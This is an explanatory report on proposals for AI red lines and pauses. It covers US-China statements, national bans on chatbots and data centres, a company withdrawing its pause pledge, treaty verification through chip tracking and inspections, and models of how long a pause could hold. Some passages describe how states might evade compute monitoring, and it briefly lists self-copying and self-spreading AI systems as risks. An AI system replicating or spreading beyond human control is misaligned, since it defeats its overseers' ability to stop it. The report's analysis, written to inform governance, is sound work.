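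The clearest joint promise came on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima. According to both governments' published accounts, the two leaders affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is a red line in the strict sense, because it forbids one act without restricting other military uses of AI.

Neither side gave up much by agreeing to the statement. The United States had already said in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review that it would keep a human "in the loop" for decisions to use nuclear weapons, and few leaders would want to hand that power to a machine. The statement is not legally binding, and either side could abandon it in secret. To check compliance, inspectors would have to examine the most closely guarded systems a nuclear state has, which is an extreme case of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security.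 They would also have to judge what counts as human control, since an officer with two minutes to approve a computer's recommendation is in the loop but may have little influence on the decision.

After a summit between Trump and Xi in September 2026, the United States announced that the two governments had agreed to a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel doesn't stop either side from building anything. It could help in an emergency if one government used it to explain that a runaway program was an accident before the other treated it as an attack. But the other government would have to answer, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

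The latest promise is the least clear. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November 2026. On 20 November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks included such an agreement. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026).

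If Bessent's version is right, the promise made in Shenzhen covers far more than the one made in Lima. But the evidence for it is an American official's television interview. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the promise would work. "Involved" could describe a commander who approves every strike, or one who switches on a system in the morning and lets it choose targets all day. A strict reading of the promise might even rule out the automatic guns that warships use against incoming missiles, which neither navy has announced it is giving up. Without a text, a government that suspected a breach couldn't show that one had occurred.

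### An appeal for red lines by the end of 2026

Campaigners have asked for much firmer commitments. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including Nobel laureates and leading AI researchers. The call left the choice of red lines to governments but gave examples, such as AI control of nuclear weapons and systems that copy themselves without human approval.

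The United States rejected global rules within days, when Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that his country opposed centralised international control of AI. He took the same position at a summit in India the following February. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) presents "the rejection of global governance" as part of the American message there.

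China has been keener on international bodies. In 2026 it hosted the launch of the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization. IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* calls it the first intergovernmental organisation devoted to AI. Its aims are AI development and coordinated governance, not bans on particular acts.

With less than a month until the deadline, governments have not concluded the agreement that the Call's signatories wanted. Parts of it exist elsewhere. The Lima statement covers nuclear decisions, and Europe's bans cover some forms of surveillance and manipulation. The deadline put little pressure on anyone because no major power had accepted it, so no leader will suffer politically at home for missing it. Some researchers have gone further than the Call and drafted treaties that would pause advanced AI development altogether, but no government has adopted one.

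### Countries that blocked a chatbot

Governments have been readier to stop AI products and buildings than AI research. The table shows the best-known cases.

| Stop | Dates | Length | Condition for lifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy | 31 March to 28 April 2023 | Four weeks | Clearer privacy information, a way to refuse use of personal data for training, and age checks |
| Grok in Indonesia | 10 January to 1 February 2026 | Three weeks | Written undertakings from Grok's owner; the ministry may block it again |
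| Grok in Malaysia | 11 to 23 January 2026 | 12 days | Confirmation that safeguards were in place |
| New data centres in Singapore | 2019 to January 2022 | About three years | A new selection process with strict energy standards |
| New data-centre grid connections around Dublin | 2021 to December 2025 | About four years | New centres must supply power or storage to match their demand |

After a leak of ChatGPT users' data, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. The authority also doubted that OpenAI had a legal basis for training its models on Italians' personal information, and objected that nothing kept young children off the service. OpenAI responded by blocking access from Italy. About two weeks later, the authority published its conditions. OpenAI met enough of them by the end of April for the service to return, with a fuller system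 of age checks due later.

David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), compared the work of programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site where people share code. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days of the block, then recovered. Searches for tools that disguise a user's location rose over the same period. Programmers may have got round the block or gone back to their old ways of working, but the searches suggest that a good number got round it.

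Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok after it was used to make sexual images of real people, including women and children, without their consent. Both countries lifted their blocks after the company promised better safeguards. Users could get round the blocks with a virtual private network, which makes a computer appear to be in another country.

These blocks worked quickly because the conditions were easy to meet. Each regulator objected to a specific fault, the company wanted to keep its users, and officials could check the fix by using the product. Grok's owner also faced complaints in many other countries at the same time, so the two blocks probably explain only part of the changes. Neither the Italian authority nor the two Asian governments tried to stop a company from developing a more capable model. A government that wanted to do that would be asking the company to give up much more,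 and it couldn't check compliance by testing a chatbot.

### Stops on data centres

Some governments have paused the building of large data centres, which AI companies need to train and run their models, but mostly for reasons other than halting AI. Singapore paused new data centres in 2019 because they were using a growing share of the small country's electricity and land. It began accepting proposals again in 2022, but made applicants compete for limited capacity. In 2023 it chose four, with about 80 megawatts between them, which is less than a single large AI data centre can use.

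Much of the demand moved to Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore. Johor had few large data centres in 2021 but became one of the busiest markets in South-East Asia within about three years. Cheap land and power would have attracted some developers anyway. Still, Singapore's experience shows that although a finished data centre is harder to move than a bitcoin mine, a company can choose another site before construction begins.

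On 3 November 2026, towns and counties in 10 US states voted on 41 measures to restrict data centres, by CNBC's count. Opponents of the industry won nearly all of them, Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only victory was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents complained of higher electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

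Local votes are well suited to stopping data centres, which are impossible to hide and need permits and a power connection, and the people who voted against one live close enough to notice if work begins. But each vote binds only one place. A developer can move the project to a state that wants the tax revenue, or to another country, and the company that rents the computers may hardly notice. Dozens of refusals could slow the industry if they push projects to sites with worse power supplies, but they would affect film-streaming services as well as dangerous training runs. A developer could also meet many of the objections by paying for its own power and water.

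### A company that withdrew its promise to pause

One of the firmest promises to pause AI development came from a company. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy under which it would stop training more powerful models if it couldn't put adequate safety measures in place in time. Because it named a condition for stopping, this was closer to a real pause than anything in the White House Accord. But Anthropic wrote the condition, judged whether it applied, and could change the policy with its own board's approval.

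In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that such a promise made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. The change from its 2023 position largely fits the time inconsistency argument. A pause was easy to promise when the models that might trigger it were years away, but the promise became harder to keep as those models got closer and rivals caught up.

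The withdrawal was public, so it drew some criticism. The organisers of a November 2026 statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" cited the decision among their reasons, *The Next Web* reported. The revised policy still allows for a delay if Anthropic itself judges both that it leads the field and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

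## How compliance with an AI pause could be checked

Fear of falling behind competitors led Anthropic to drop its promise to pause, and it affects governments too. US Vice President JD Vance said he was unsure about pausing dangerous AI development, partly because China might not pause too. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a paper on monitoring AI data centres, quotes his remark to argue for checks that both sides could trust. Nearly all detailed proposals for such checks rely on tracking the specialised chips that train AI models.

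### Why the proposals rely on chips

Chips are easier to account for than the electricity, data and skilled staff that developers also need. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that electricity has many other uses, while algorithms and stored data take up very little space. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips.

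Those chips come from very few factories. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make their fast memory, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could watch all these sites, but China is building its own supply chain, which would add more sites to watch.

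Most of the world's AI computing power is in a fairly small number of large data centres, but nobody outside government has a complete map. Koopmanschap and Barten cite counts by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI had located the buildings for only 15 percent of the chips, though it had looked only for large sites and used only public information. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. That is at least ten times as many as a frontier training run needs, although these chips are unlikely to be in one place. Some were probably smuggled. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

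Another advantage of basing a rule on computing power is that officials can measure it before a model exists. Nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and tests of a finished model can miss dangers the testers didn't think of. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the amount of computation as an indirect but objective measure of risk.

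### A draft treaty, step by step

The most complete draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Aaron Scher, Barnett and two colleagues at MIRI published in 2025. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states and sit on the coalition's executive council, which could act only if both agreed. A technical body would run inspections.

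The draft would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. That is a hundredth of the level at which President Biden's order required companies to report, and a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, a developer would have to hand over its code and data for review, use only approved techniques, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. A separate limit of 10²³ would apply to further training of existing models, because many of them are public and nobody could recall them.

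Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest 10²⁵, and two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would set the ban at 10²⁷, a thousand times the limit in the MIRI draft.

Within 120 days, each country would have to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into a declared facility. The H100 is an Nvidia chip for data centres, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Large data centres could stay where they were, and owners whose chips were moved could keep using them remotely. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. The coalition would track new chips from the factory to a declared facility, stop production wherever it couldn't track them, and normally refuse sales to countries outside the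 agreement.

At the declared facilities, inspectors would use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some of the work operators reported. Companies could keep running existing models. If inspectors couldn't tell what some chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off, and the inspectors would check that they stayed off.

The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train, allow training to be spread across small sites, or improve AI chips. Inspectors would interview researchers and track where they worked. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to progress. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists 28 possible ways to check such limits, including searches under warrant and reviews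 of training code, but warns that some are not ready and others may prove undesirable.

A country that suspected a violation could demand an explanation within five days and then ask for a challenge inspection. The suspected country would have to open the site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. If the council found a violation, it could call for sanctions or require the country to give up chips. As a last resort, members could sabotage, seize or bomb the equipment, and the others would promise not to retaliate.

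The council has to approve each challenge inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The Soviet Union's veto in the Security Council weakened the ban on biological weapons in the same way. The draft partly makes up for this by placing permanent inspectors at declared sites and leaving both governments free to use their own intelligence agencies. But challenge inspections would matter most at secret, undeclared sites, which would have no permanent inspectors.

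The threat of force is also much more credible against a small country than against a nuclear power. Barnett thinks leaders worried enough to stop their own AI programmes would probably be willing to enforce the rules on others. They might still hesitate to bomb a data centre in China or the United States. If one of those two caught the other breaking the pause, the violator would probably face sanctions and a return to the race.

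A country could leave the agreement with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to disable its large groups of chips or hand them over. It would remain open to attack if it then tried to build superintelligence. A government leaving to build advanced AI would have a strong reason to keep its chips, and the drafters acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

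### Which checks exist now

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that operators describe their work truthfully, that the work follows the rules, that known data centres do no other work, and that no hidden data centres exist. A cheat will exploit whichever task the inspectors do worst. If inspectors would catch 90 percent of violations on the first three tasks but only 30 percent of hidden data centres, a cheat would build a hidden one and face about a 30 percent chance of detection.

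Six largely independent methods, which Baker and colleagues call layers, could contribute to all four tasks.

| Layer | How it would work | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep signed records of the work they have done | Some features are on sale, but skilled attackers could probably defeat them |
| Network taps | Separate devices sample the data that passes between chips | Needs development |
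| Physical sensors | Power meters and similar instruments show whether reported work explains all the chips' activity | Needs development |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through protected channels | Could start soon; effectiveness uncertain |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and compare their answers | Could start soon; effectiveness uncertain |
| National intelligence | Governments use their own spies and surveillance | In use; outsiders can't easily check the findings |

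The methods that could start soonest depend on people. Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors could begin visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. They expect most of the technical methods to take years. Greater access can often substitute for missing technology, but it requires governments to reveal more.

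Security features inside the chips would give the most detailed evidence, because they could record the code and data directly. But Baker and colleagues report that individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the hardware security of leading companies. Manufacturers usually can't repair such flaws after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing just 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

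Separate devices avoid part of this problem because engineers could attach them to existing chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes a way to log the traffic into and out of a group of chips, but inspectors would still need other tools to determine from the log whether the operator had obeyed the rules. Gan's model suggests that cheaper monitoring would also help a pause last longer.

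AI training can be hard to tell apart from other computing work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that software has recognised training with 95 percent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but that would still mean about 50 mistakes in every 1,000 jobs. Scher and Thiergart expect such methods to do worse against a government trying to evade detection. They see more promise in slowing the connections between groups of chips. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does, so slow connections would prevent large training runs while letting people use existing models.

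Governments may soon get better at tracking chips across borders. The Chip Security Act, a bill that Congress has been considering for its annual defence law, would require exported AI chips to have a way to check their location. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirement "potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia, a member of the association, told Representative Bill Foster that it could be done, though the company put nothing in writing.

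Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the version a House committee passed in March gives officials up to a year to impose the requirement. The bill also lets them choose "periodic" audits, which a smuggler might anticipate, instead of location signals. Rehman has no legal training, but Munich's ticket inspectors similarly lost the advantage of surprise when regular fare dodgers learned to recognise them. The bill covers only chips that go abroad, so it would help Washington monitor other countries but would not assure Beijing about chips in the United States.

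Finding hidden data centres is likely to be the weakest part of the verification system. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably find a site with about 10,000 H100s, which draws around 10 megawatts, but the smaller a site is, the more it looks like an ordinary commercial building. That estimate comes from one study using public data, and intelligence agencies may do better. Still, the draft treaty's limit is 16 chips, about 600 times fewer than satellites can reliably find. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 1,000 hidden H100s could complete a banned training run in 12 days. To find sites too small for satellites to detect reliably, inspectors would have to depend on sales records, compulsory reporting and informants.

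### How governments could lose the option

Even if the draft treaty would work today, it might not in a few years. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett describes 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI and rates how easily they could reverse each one.

| Area | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Operators learn to defeat monitoring | Governments lose track of existing chips or of new production | None |
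| Training limits | None | Training spreads across small sites; research limits fail | Algorithms improve; a new and cheaper approach to AI appears |
| Dangerous models | None | None | Developers build one; it leaks or they release it; one begins to spread by itself |
| Politics | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspection; threats of punishment aren't credible | Society comes to depend on AI; power spreads to more countries | None |

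These ratings are the judgement of one researcher, Barnett, who helped write the treaty whose chances they assess. The general pattern is still plausible, because governments can change their minds about inspections, but nobody can erase knowledge of a better algorithm once it has spread.

Chips become harder to control as they spread. Even if most stay in a few countries, the number elsewhere may grow large enough for a secret training run. Barnett adds that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips. Some might also move them abroad, as Chinese bitcoin miners did with their machines. A long public negotiation could therefore make the agreement harder to check.

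Better algorithms weaken the training limit itself. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose that a dangerous model would take 10²⁶ operations to train today and that the limit is 10²⁴. If the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, it will reach the limit after t years, where

10²⁶ / gᵗ = 10²⁴, so t = ln 100 / ln g.

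With g equal to 3, the slowest estimate, t is 4.2 years, after which a developer could build the dangerous model without breaking the limit. With g equal to 60, t is just over a year. The starting figure of 10²⁶ is invented, but the limit weakens at the same rate whatever the starting figure.

To keep the same protection at the slowest rate, governments would have to cut the limit by a factor of 81 over four years, to about 1.2 × 10²². The largest group of chips that could escape monitoring would have to shrink in proportion, from 16 H100s to a fifth of one, so inspectors would have to check powerful home computers. The treaty's research restrictions are meant to prevent this. If they slowed progress from a factor of 3 a year to about 1.7, the 4.2 years would become 8.4.

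Someone also has to keep lowering the limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel lower it whenever a model matches an earlier one's performance with less computation. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the head of the technical body could lower it at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it. Vetoes usually make a halt more durable, but a veto here would keep the old limit in place while developers learned to build more capable models within it. A government that wanted a looser halt could get one by not approving the change.

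A dangerous model would be harder to control than its training. Developers normally train a model on many chips at once and save copies along the way. The largest public models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. South Africa could show inspectors the uranium from its dismantled bombs, but a company has no comparable way to prove that it has deleted every copy of a model. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

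In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing AI systems did not obviously speed up AI research enough to make running them dangerous, and they designed their treaty on that assumption. Barnett reports that companies have since been racing to automate that research. If a model can already do much of it, letting companies run existing models would undermine the limits on human researchers.

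The political obstacles grow more slowly. As businesses, armies and individuals come to rely on AI, stopping it will cause losses that voters notice, and investors will already have spent money on data centres expecting continued progress. A treaty that lets people keep using existing models would reduce the resistance, but it wouldn't satisfy investors who had paid for better ones.

### Limits on computing and limits on use

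Checking a ban on something an AI system does, such as copying itself, requires evidence from inside the system. A satellite can show that a data centre exists and roughly how much power it uses, but not how the software running there will behave.

To check a promise about a model's behaviour, inspectors would need to know that they were testing the same model the other country used. They would also need a test that revealed the forbidden behaviour without exposing secrets. Scher and Thiergart think secure hardware could help confirm the model's identity and protect secrets, but say the science of testing models is too immature to establish many important properties. To check a rule about use, inspectors would also have to monitor every copy of the model.

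Small systems make verification harder. Baker and colleagues observe that a narrow military application may need little computing power, so even a perfect count of large data centres could miss it. Tracking chips would therefore do almost nothing to verify the promise Biden and Xi made in Lima to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons.

A limit on computing is easier to check but less closely connected to the harm. It would ban a large model for studying proteins unless officials granted an exception, and might allow a small model that helps people make weapons. Compliance is also only partly visible from outside, because a data centre training a forbidden model can look much like one running a permitted model. Inspectors can be most confident when the chips are switched off, but the country would then lose their legitimate uses as well.

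The 1963 test ban covered only tests that each side could detect from a distance. An AI agreement modelled on it would begin with very large training runs and leave most uses of AI to national law. That would be easier to verify than a list of forbidden behaviours, but like the test ban, it would leave out a great deal of dangerous activity.

### Military sites, research and concentrated power

Military and intelligence data centres are among those a rival would most want to inspect. A government might obstruct inspectors to protect other secrets, as Iraq did. The draft treaty would allow sensitive sites to rely more on automated checks and give foreigners less access. Scher and colleagues admit that other members might consider this unfair. This exception would also give a government that wanted to cheat a reason to classify a data centre as military.

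Baker and colleagues suggest equipment that could examine secret data and report only whether a site had passed. Both sides would have to inspect how it is designed and made, since each might suspect the other of rigging it to spy or cheat. The equipment would do the job of a neutral inspector, which rivals have seldom been willing to trust.

The limits on research could do harm even if every country obeyed them. The draft exempts work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, but forbids teaching, funding or publishing prohibited research. Its drafters call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea" but defend it as necessary to keep the limits on chips effective. That argument holds if the pause has to last for years, but the research limits might not be needed for a pause of a few months.

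The line between permitted and forbidden work would be hard to draw because the draft restricts research that would "materially advance" the world toward superintelligence, and nobody can be sure in advance which discoveries will do that. American rules on gain-of-function research have the same weakness. The draft could also hold back some safety research, since any training run above 10²² operations could use only techniques on an approved list.

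Verification would also give its operators a lot of power. They would know where the world's AI chips were and what people did with them, and some versions would let them switch the chips off. Baker and colleagues recommend monitoring only large-scale computing and requiring several parties to approve any use of such a switch. In the MIRI draft, the United States and China could amend the treaty without the other members' consent.

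Scher and colleagues reply that racing ahead would concentrate power far more, because ten people or fewer might control the first superintelligence. This is a strong argument for readers who expect superintelligence soon and think its makers could control it. Someone who doubts either point would be accepting a powerful surveillance system to prevent a danger that might not arise in that form.

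## How long an AI pause between rivals could last

Even if the United States and China could check each other's data centres well enough to begin a pause, they would still have to decide how long it should last. *AI 2040* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI progress, describes a scenario called Plan A, which the group recommends rather than predicts. In the scenario, the two governments reach an agreement in 2029, a year before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived. They let AI improve under joint supervision until it matches the top human experts in 2035, then pause for five years and restart in 2040.

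*Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the scenario, explains the terms. The two governments jointly control the supply of new chips, trace existing ones, and put nearly all of them in data centres that both sides can audit. The AI Futures Project estimates that the governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. From the early 2030s, they raise a ceiling on AI capability together, at the same rate. During the pause, researchers use expert-level AI to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

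The essay also gives three reasons why the pause should end. Agreements between rivals tend to collapse, as the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia did. A secret project using the missing 1.5 percent of chips might produce a dangerous AI after a decade or more. And as chips and algorithms improve, a small laboratory might eventually do what now takes a huge data centre. These reasons suggest a limit of a decade or more. In a model by Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, however, a pause can stop being worth keeping in under two years.

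### A leader and a follower

Gan's model has two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind it. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. If the leader stops, the follower has less left to learn as it gets closer, so it slows down and takes more than six months to catch up. Gan uses 12 months, following the AI Futures Project's estimate.

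A simplified version takes two lines. Let G be the gap in capability, a the follower's speed from its own research, and δ the share of the gap that it closes each month by learning from the leader. Once the leader stops, the gap changes at the rate

dG/dt = −(a + δG),

and the follower catches up after

T = (1/δ) ln(1 + δG₀/a)

months, where G₀ is the gap at the start. Suppose learning from the leader at first contributes 3.9 times as much as the follower's own research. The follower then begins at 4.9 times the speed it could manage alone and slows to that speed as the gap closes, so a six-month gap takes 12 months to close. In Gan's full model, where better AI also speeds up research, learning supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress at the start.

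In a joint pause, both countries stop improving their AI but keep adding chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so it quadruples every year. Each quadrupling only doubles the speed of research, so a secret programme launched in month 24 would start out researching four times as fast as one launched on the first day, although the leader's AI would be no further ahead.

The response window is the time the leader has to discover the secret programme and restart its own before the follower overtakes it. If T(d) is the catch-up time for a programme launched in month d, and restarting takes ℓ months, the window is

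w(d) = T(d) − ℓ.

With an immediate restart, the window for catching a cheating follower before it overtakes the leader falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 months after two. An inspection system that always finds cheating within ten months would be good enough at the start, but a year later it could find the cheating too late.

### When monitoring costs more than it is worth

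As the window shrinks, inspectors have to work faster, which costs more. Let m be the average number of times a month that monitoring would turn up evidence of a secret advance. The chance of at least one finding within the window is 1 − e^(−mw). With Gan's payoffs of 2.5 for cooperating, 3.2 for a successful secret advance and 1.0 for a renewed race, that chance has to be about 32 percent to deter cheating. This requires

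m ≥ ln(2.2/1.5)/w = 0.383/w.

Monitoring costs each country 27m, in the same units as the payoffs. Since cooperating is worth 1.5 more than racing, neither country will pay for an m above 1.5/27, or 0.0556. Both conditions can hold only while

w ≥ 0.383/0.0556 ≈ 6.89 months.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (findings a month) | Value of cooperating after paying for it |
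|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

In the model, the window falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but given the cost of inspections, both countries would do better to race, which has a payoff of 1.0. Even before then, the model doesn't guarantee cooperation, because both countries will race if each expects the other to.

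### Safer cooperation, cheaper monitoring and closer rivals

An agreement can last longer if it requires both countries to do the same amount of safety research. In the main example, the follower learns about safety at half the leader's rate. In Gan's simulation, matching the leader would cut the chance of catastrophe during and after a 36-month joint pause by about a third, from 2.3 to 1.6 percent. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the 10 percent risk the game assigns to cooperation. This raises the value of cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6, which makes cheating less tempting and monitoring more worthwhile. The countries can then manage with a window of 5.44 months, and the pause remains worth keeping until month 25.5.

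Halving the cost of monitoring has a larger effect, reducing the necessary window to 3.45 months and letting cooperation last until month 31.8. The model no longer applies after that, because the example's pause is due to end at month 36 and a cheat who started later would run out of time before the scheduled restart. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries would need a window of 13.79 months but would have only 12 on the first day, so they would never begin cooperating.

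Closer rivals have less time to respond. A follower with as much computing power as the leader, but six months behind in capability, would rely on its own research and catch up in 4.4 months. The monitoring needed is inversely proportional to this window, so deterring this follower takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as a 12-month window would require (12/4.4). At the original cost, that is too expensive from the start. At half the cost, an agreement could at least begin, because 4.4 months is above the 3.45-month minimum.

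Plan A would probably leave the two countries with about equally capable AI, because by 2035 they would have spent years jointly raising a shared limit on capability and publishing their research. Any secret advance would then immediately put the country that cheated ahead, so Gan asks how large a lead would be decisive. If a decisive lead takes 12 months of full-speed progress, the pause is worth keeping until month 12.4, but if six months is enough, the pause can't begin.

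Gan's example also pauses AI once it can automate machine-learning engineering, much earlier than Plan A would. The 18.9-month figure is therefore a poor forecast for Plan A, even though Gan presents the model as a test that Plan A must pass.

### What the logic shows and what the numbers add

In the model, the window shrinks because research capacity keeps growing while both countries' AI stays frozen. If a secret programme can use that capacity, the catch-up time eventually approaches zero. An agreement that needs some minimum window then fails, unless cooperation becomes more valuable or monitoring gets cheaper.

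When the pause would fail is much less certain. Gan acknowledges having no evidence for the values assigned to national survival and strategic control in the model, and the monitoring cost is also invented. The six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time come from judgements by the AI Futures Project. Changing some of these inputs shortens the pause by months, though others have little effect.

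| Change to the main example | Last month in which the pause is worth keeping |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Full-speed development to expert level takes 36 months instead of 18 | 19.1 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would win 55 percent of control in a race, not half | 10.8 |
| Racing is as dangerous as in Gan's simulation | 10.4, and not before 6.1 |

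The result in the last row occurs because the leader can't credibly threaten to restart at first. In the simulation, a race at full speed carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, so a leader who caught the follower cheating would rather stay paused than join one. The follower believes the threat only after about six months of safety research have made a race survivable enough.

In the game, being overtaken also counts as a serious loss in itself. Yet in Gan's simulation, if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader pauses for all 36 months, the leader then restarts with its accumulated chips and still reaches the most advanced stage first, at month 39.6. Cheating helps the follower only if a temporary lead is useful, for instance in a military confrontation.

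Governments might also fear the technology too much to cheat. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a race in which the harm from winning can exceed the benefits. In Gan's numbers, a country that advances alone faces a 20 percent chance of catastrophe. If the chance were 34 percent, the expected payoff from a successful secret advance would fall to 0.66 × 5 − 0.8 = 2.5, where 5 is the value of surviving with full control and 0.8 is the cost of development. This is no more than the payoff from cooperating, so a government that believed the higher figure would have no reason to cheat, however short the window. The length of a pause may therefore depend more on what leaders believe about the danger than on how fast they build chips.

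### If chip production were capped too

Gan does not model a cap on chips, but the equations show roughly what effect one would have. If research capacity stopped growing, the secret programme would take about 15 months to catch up whenever it began, and the window would stay open.

A looser cap that let factories keep producing chips at the initial rate but not expand could also make the pause last much longer. Under Gan's assumptions, the pause fails once the stock of computing power has grown 8.9-fold, which takes 18.9 months if the stock doubles every six months. At that pace, factories initially add about 11.6 percent of the existing stock each month. If production stayed at that initial level, the stock would take about 68 months to grow 8.9-fold, longer than Plan A's five-year pause, even before counting the old chips that wear out.

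But chips are only one source of research capacity. As *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) observes, training data and algorithms would keep improving under a limit on computing power, and a better algorithm helps a secret programme much as extra chips do.

A cap on computing power would also be costly, and Plan A has none during the years before its pause. Its economy grows very fast as computing power expands, and that growth pays for a dividend to every citizen. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) acknowledges that idle computing power would be "dry tinder" if the agreement dissolved, since companies could use it to make very rapid progress. Plan A calls for destroying the computing power built since the deal if the deal breaks down. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes kill switches that each country's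 rival would control.

If those switches worked, a country that openly broke the agreement would fall back to roughly the chips it had in 2029. The switches would be less useful against a secret project, whose operators would try to remove them, but such a project would be small. Gan assumes the cheat's research capacity grows with the country's total computing power, whereas Plan A keeps nearly all chips under audit. If auditing works that well, the window depends on how fast the hidden stock of chips grows, which could be much slower than the growth in total computing power.

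*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* proposes a different way to decide when a pause ends. Governments would pause development for a fixed period and set up a new organisation at the start. Once the period ended, that organisation would specify the conditions for resuming development safely. Governments could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. This approach suits a problem when nobody can predict how long it will take to solve. But if the conditions take a long time to meet, Gan's argument implies that the agreement would need better monitoring each year to stay equally strong.

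### The case for stopping alone

A country can also pause or slow down without an agreement. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months. Much of China's progress comes from training on the output of American models and using American algorithms, so the group thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. The United States could use most of that year for safety research and speed up again if China was about to overtake it.

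The group gives several other reasons for going first. China might follow, since it also has an interest in safety. American regulators would gain experience that would help with a later treaty. American companies also can't yet protect their models from theft by a foreign state, so racing ahead could hand China the most advanced AI soon after the United States built it. The government could begin quickly, for example by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers.

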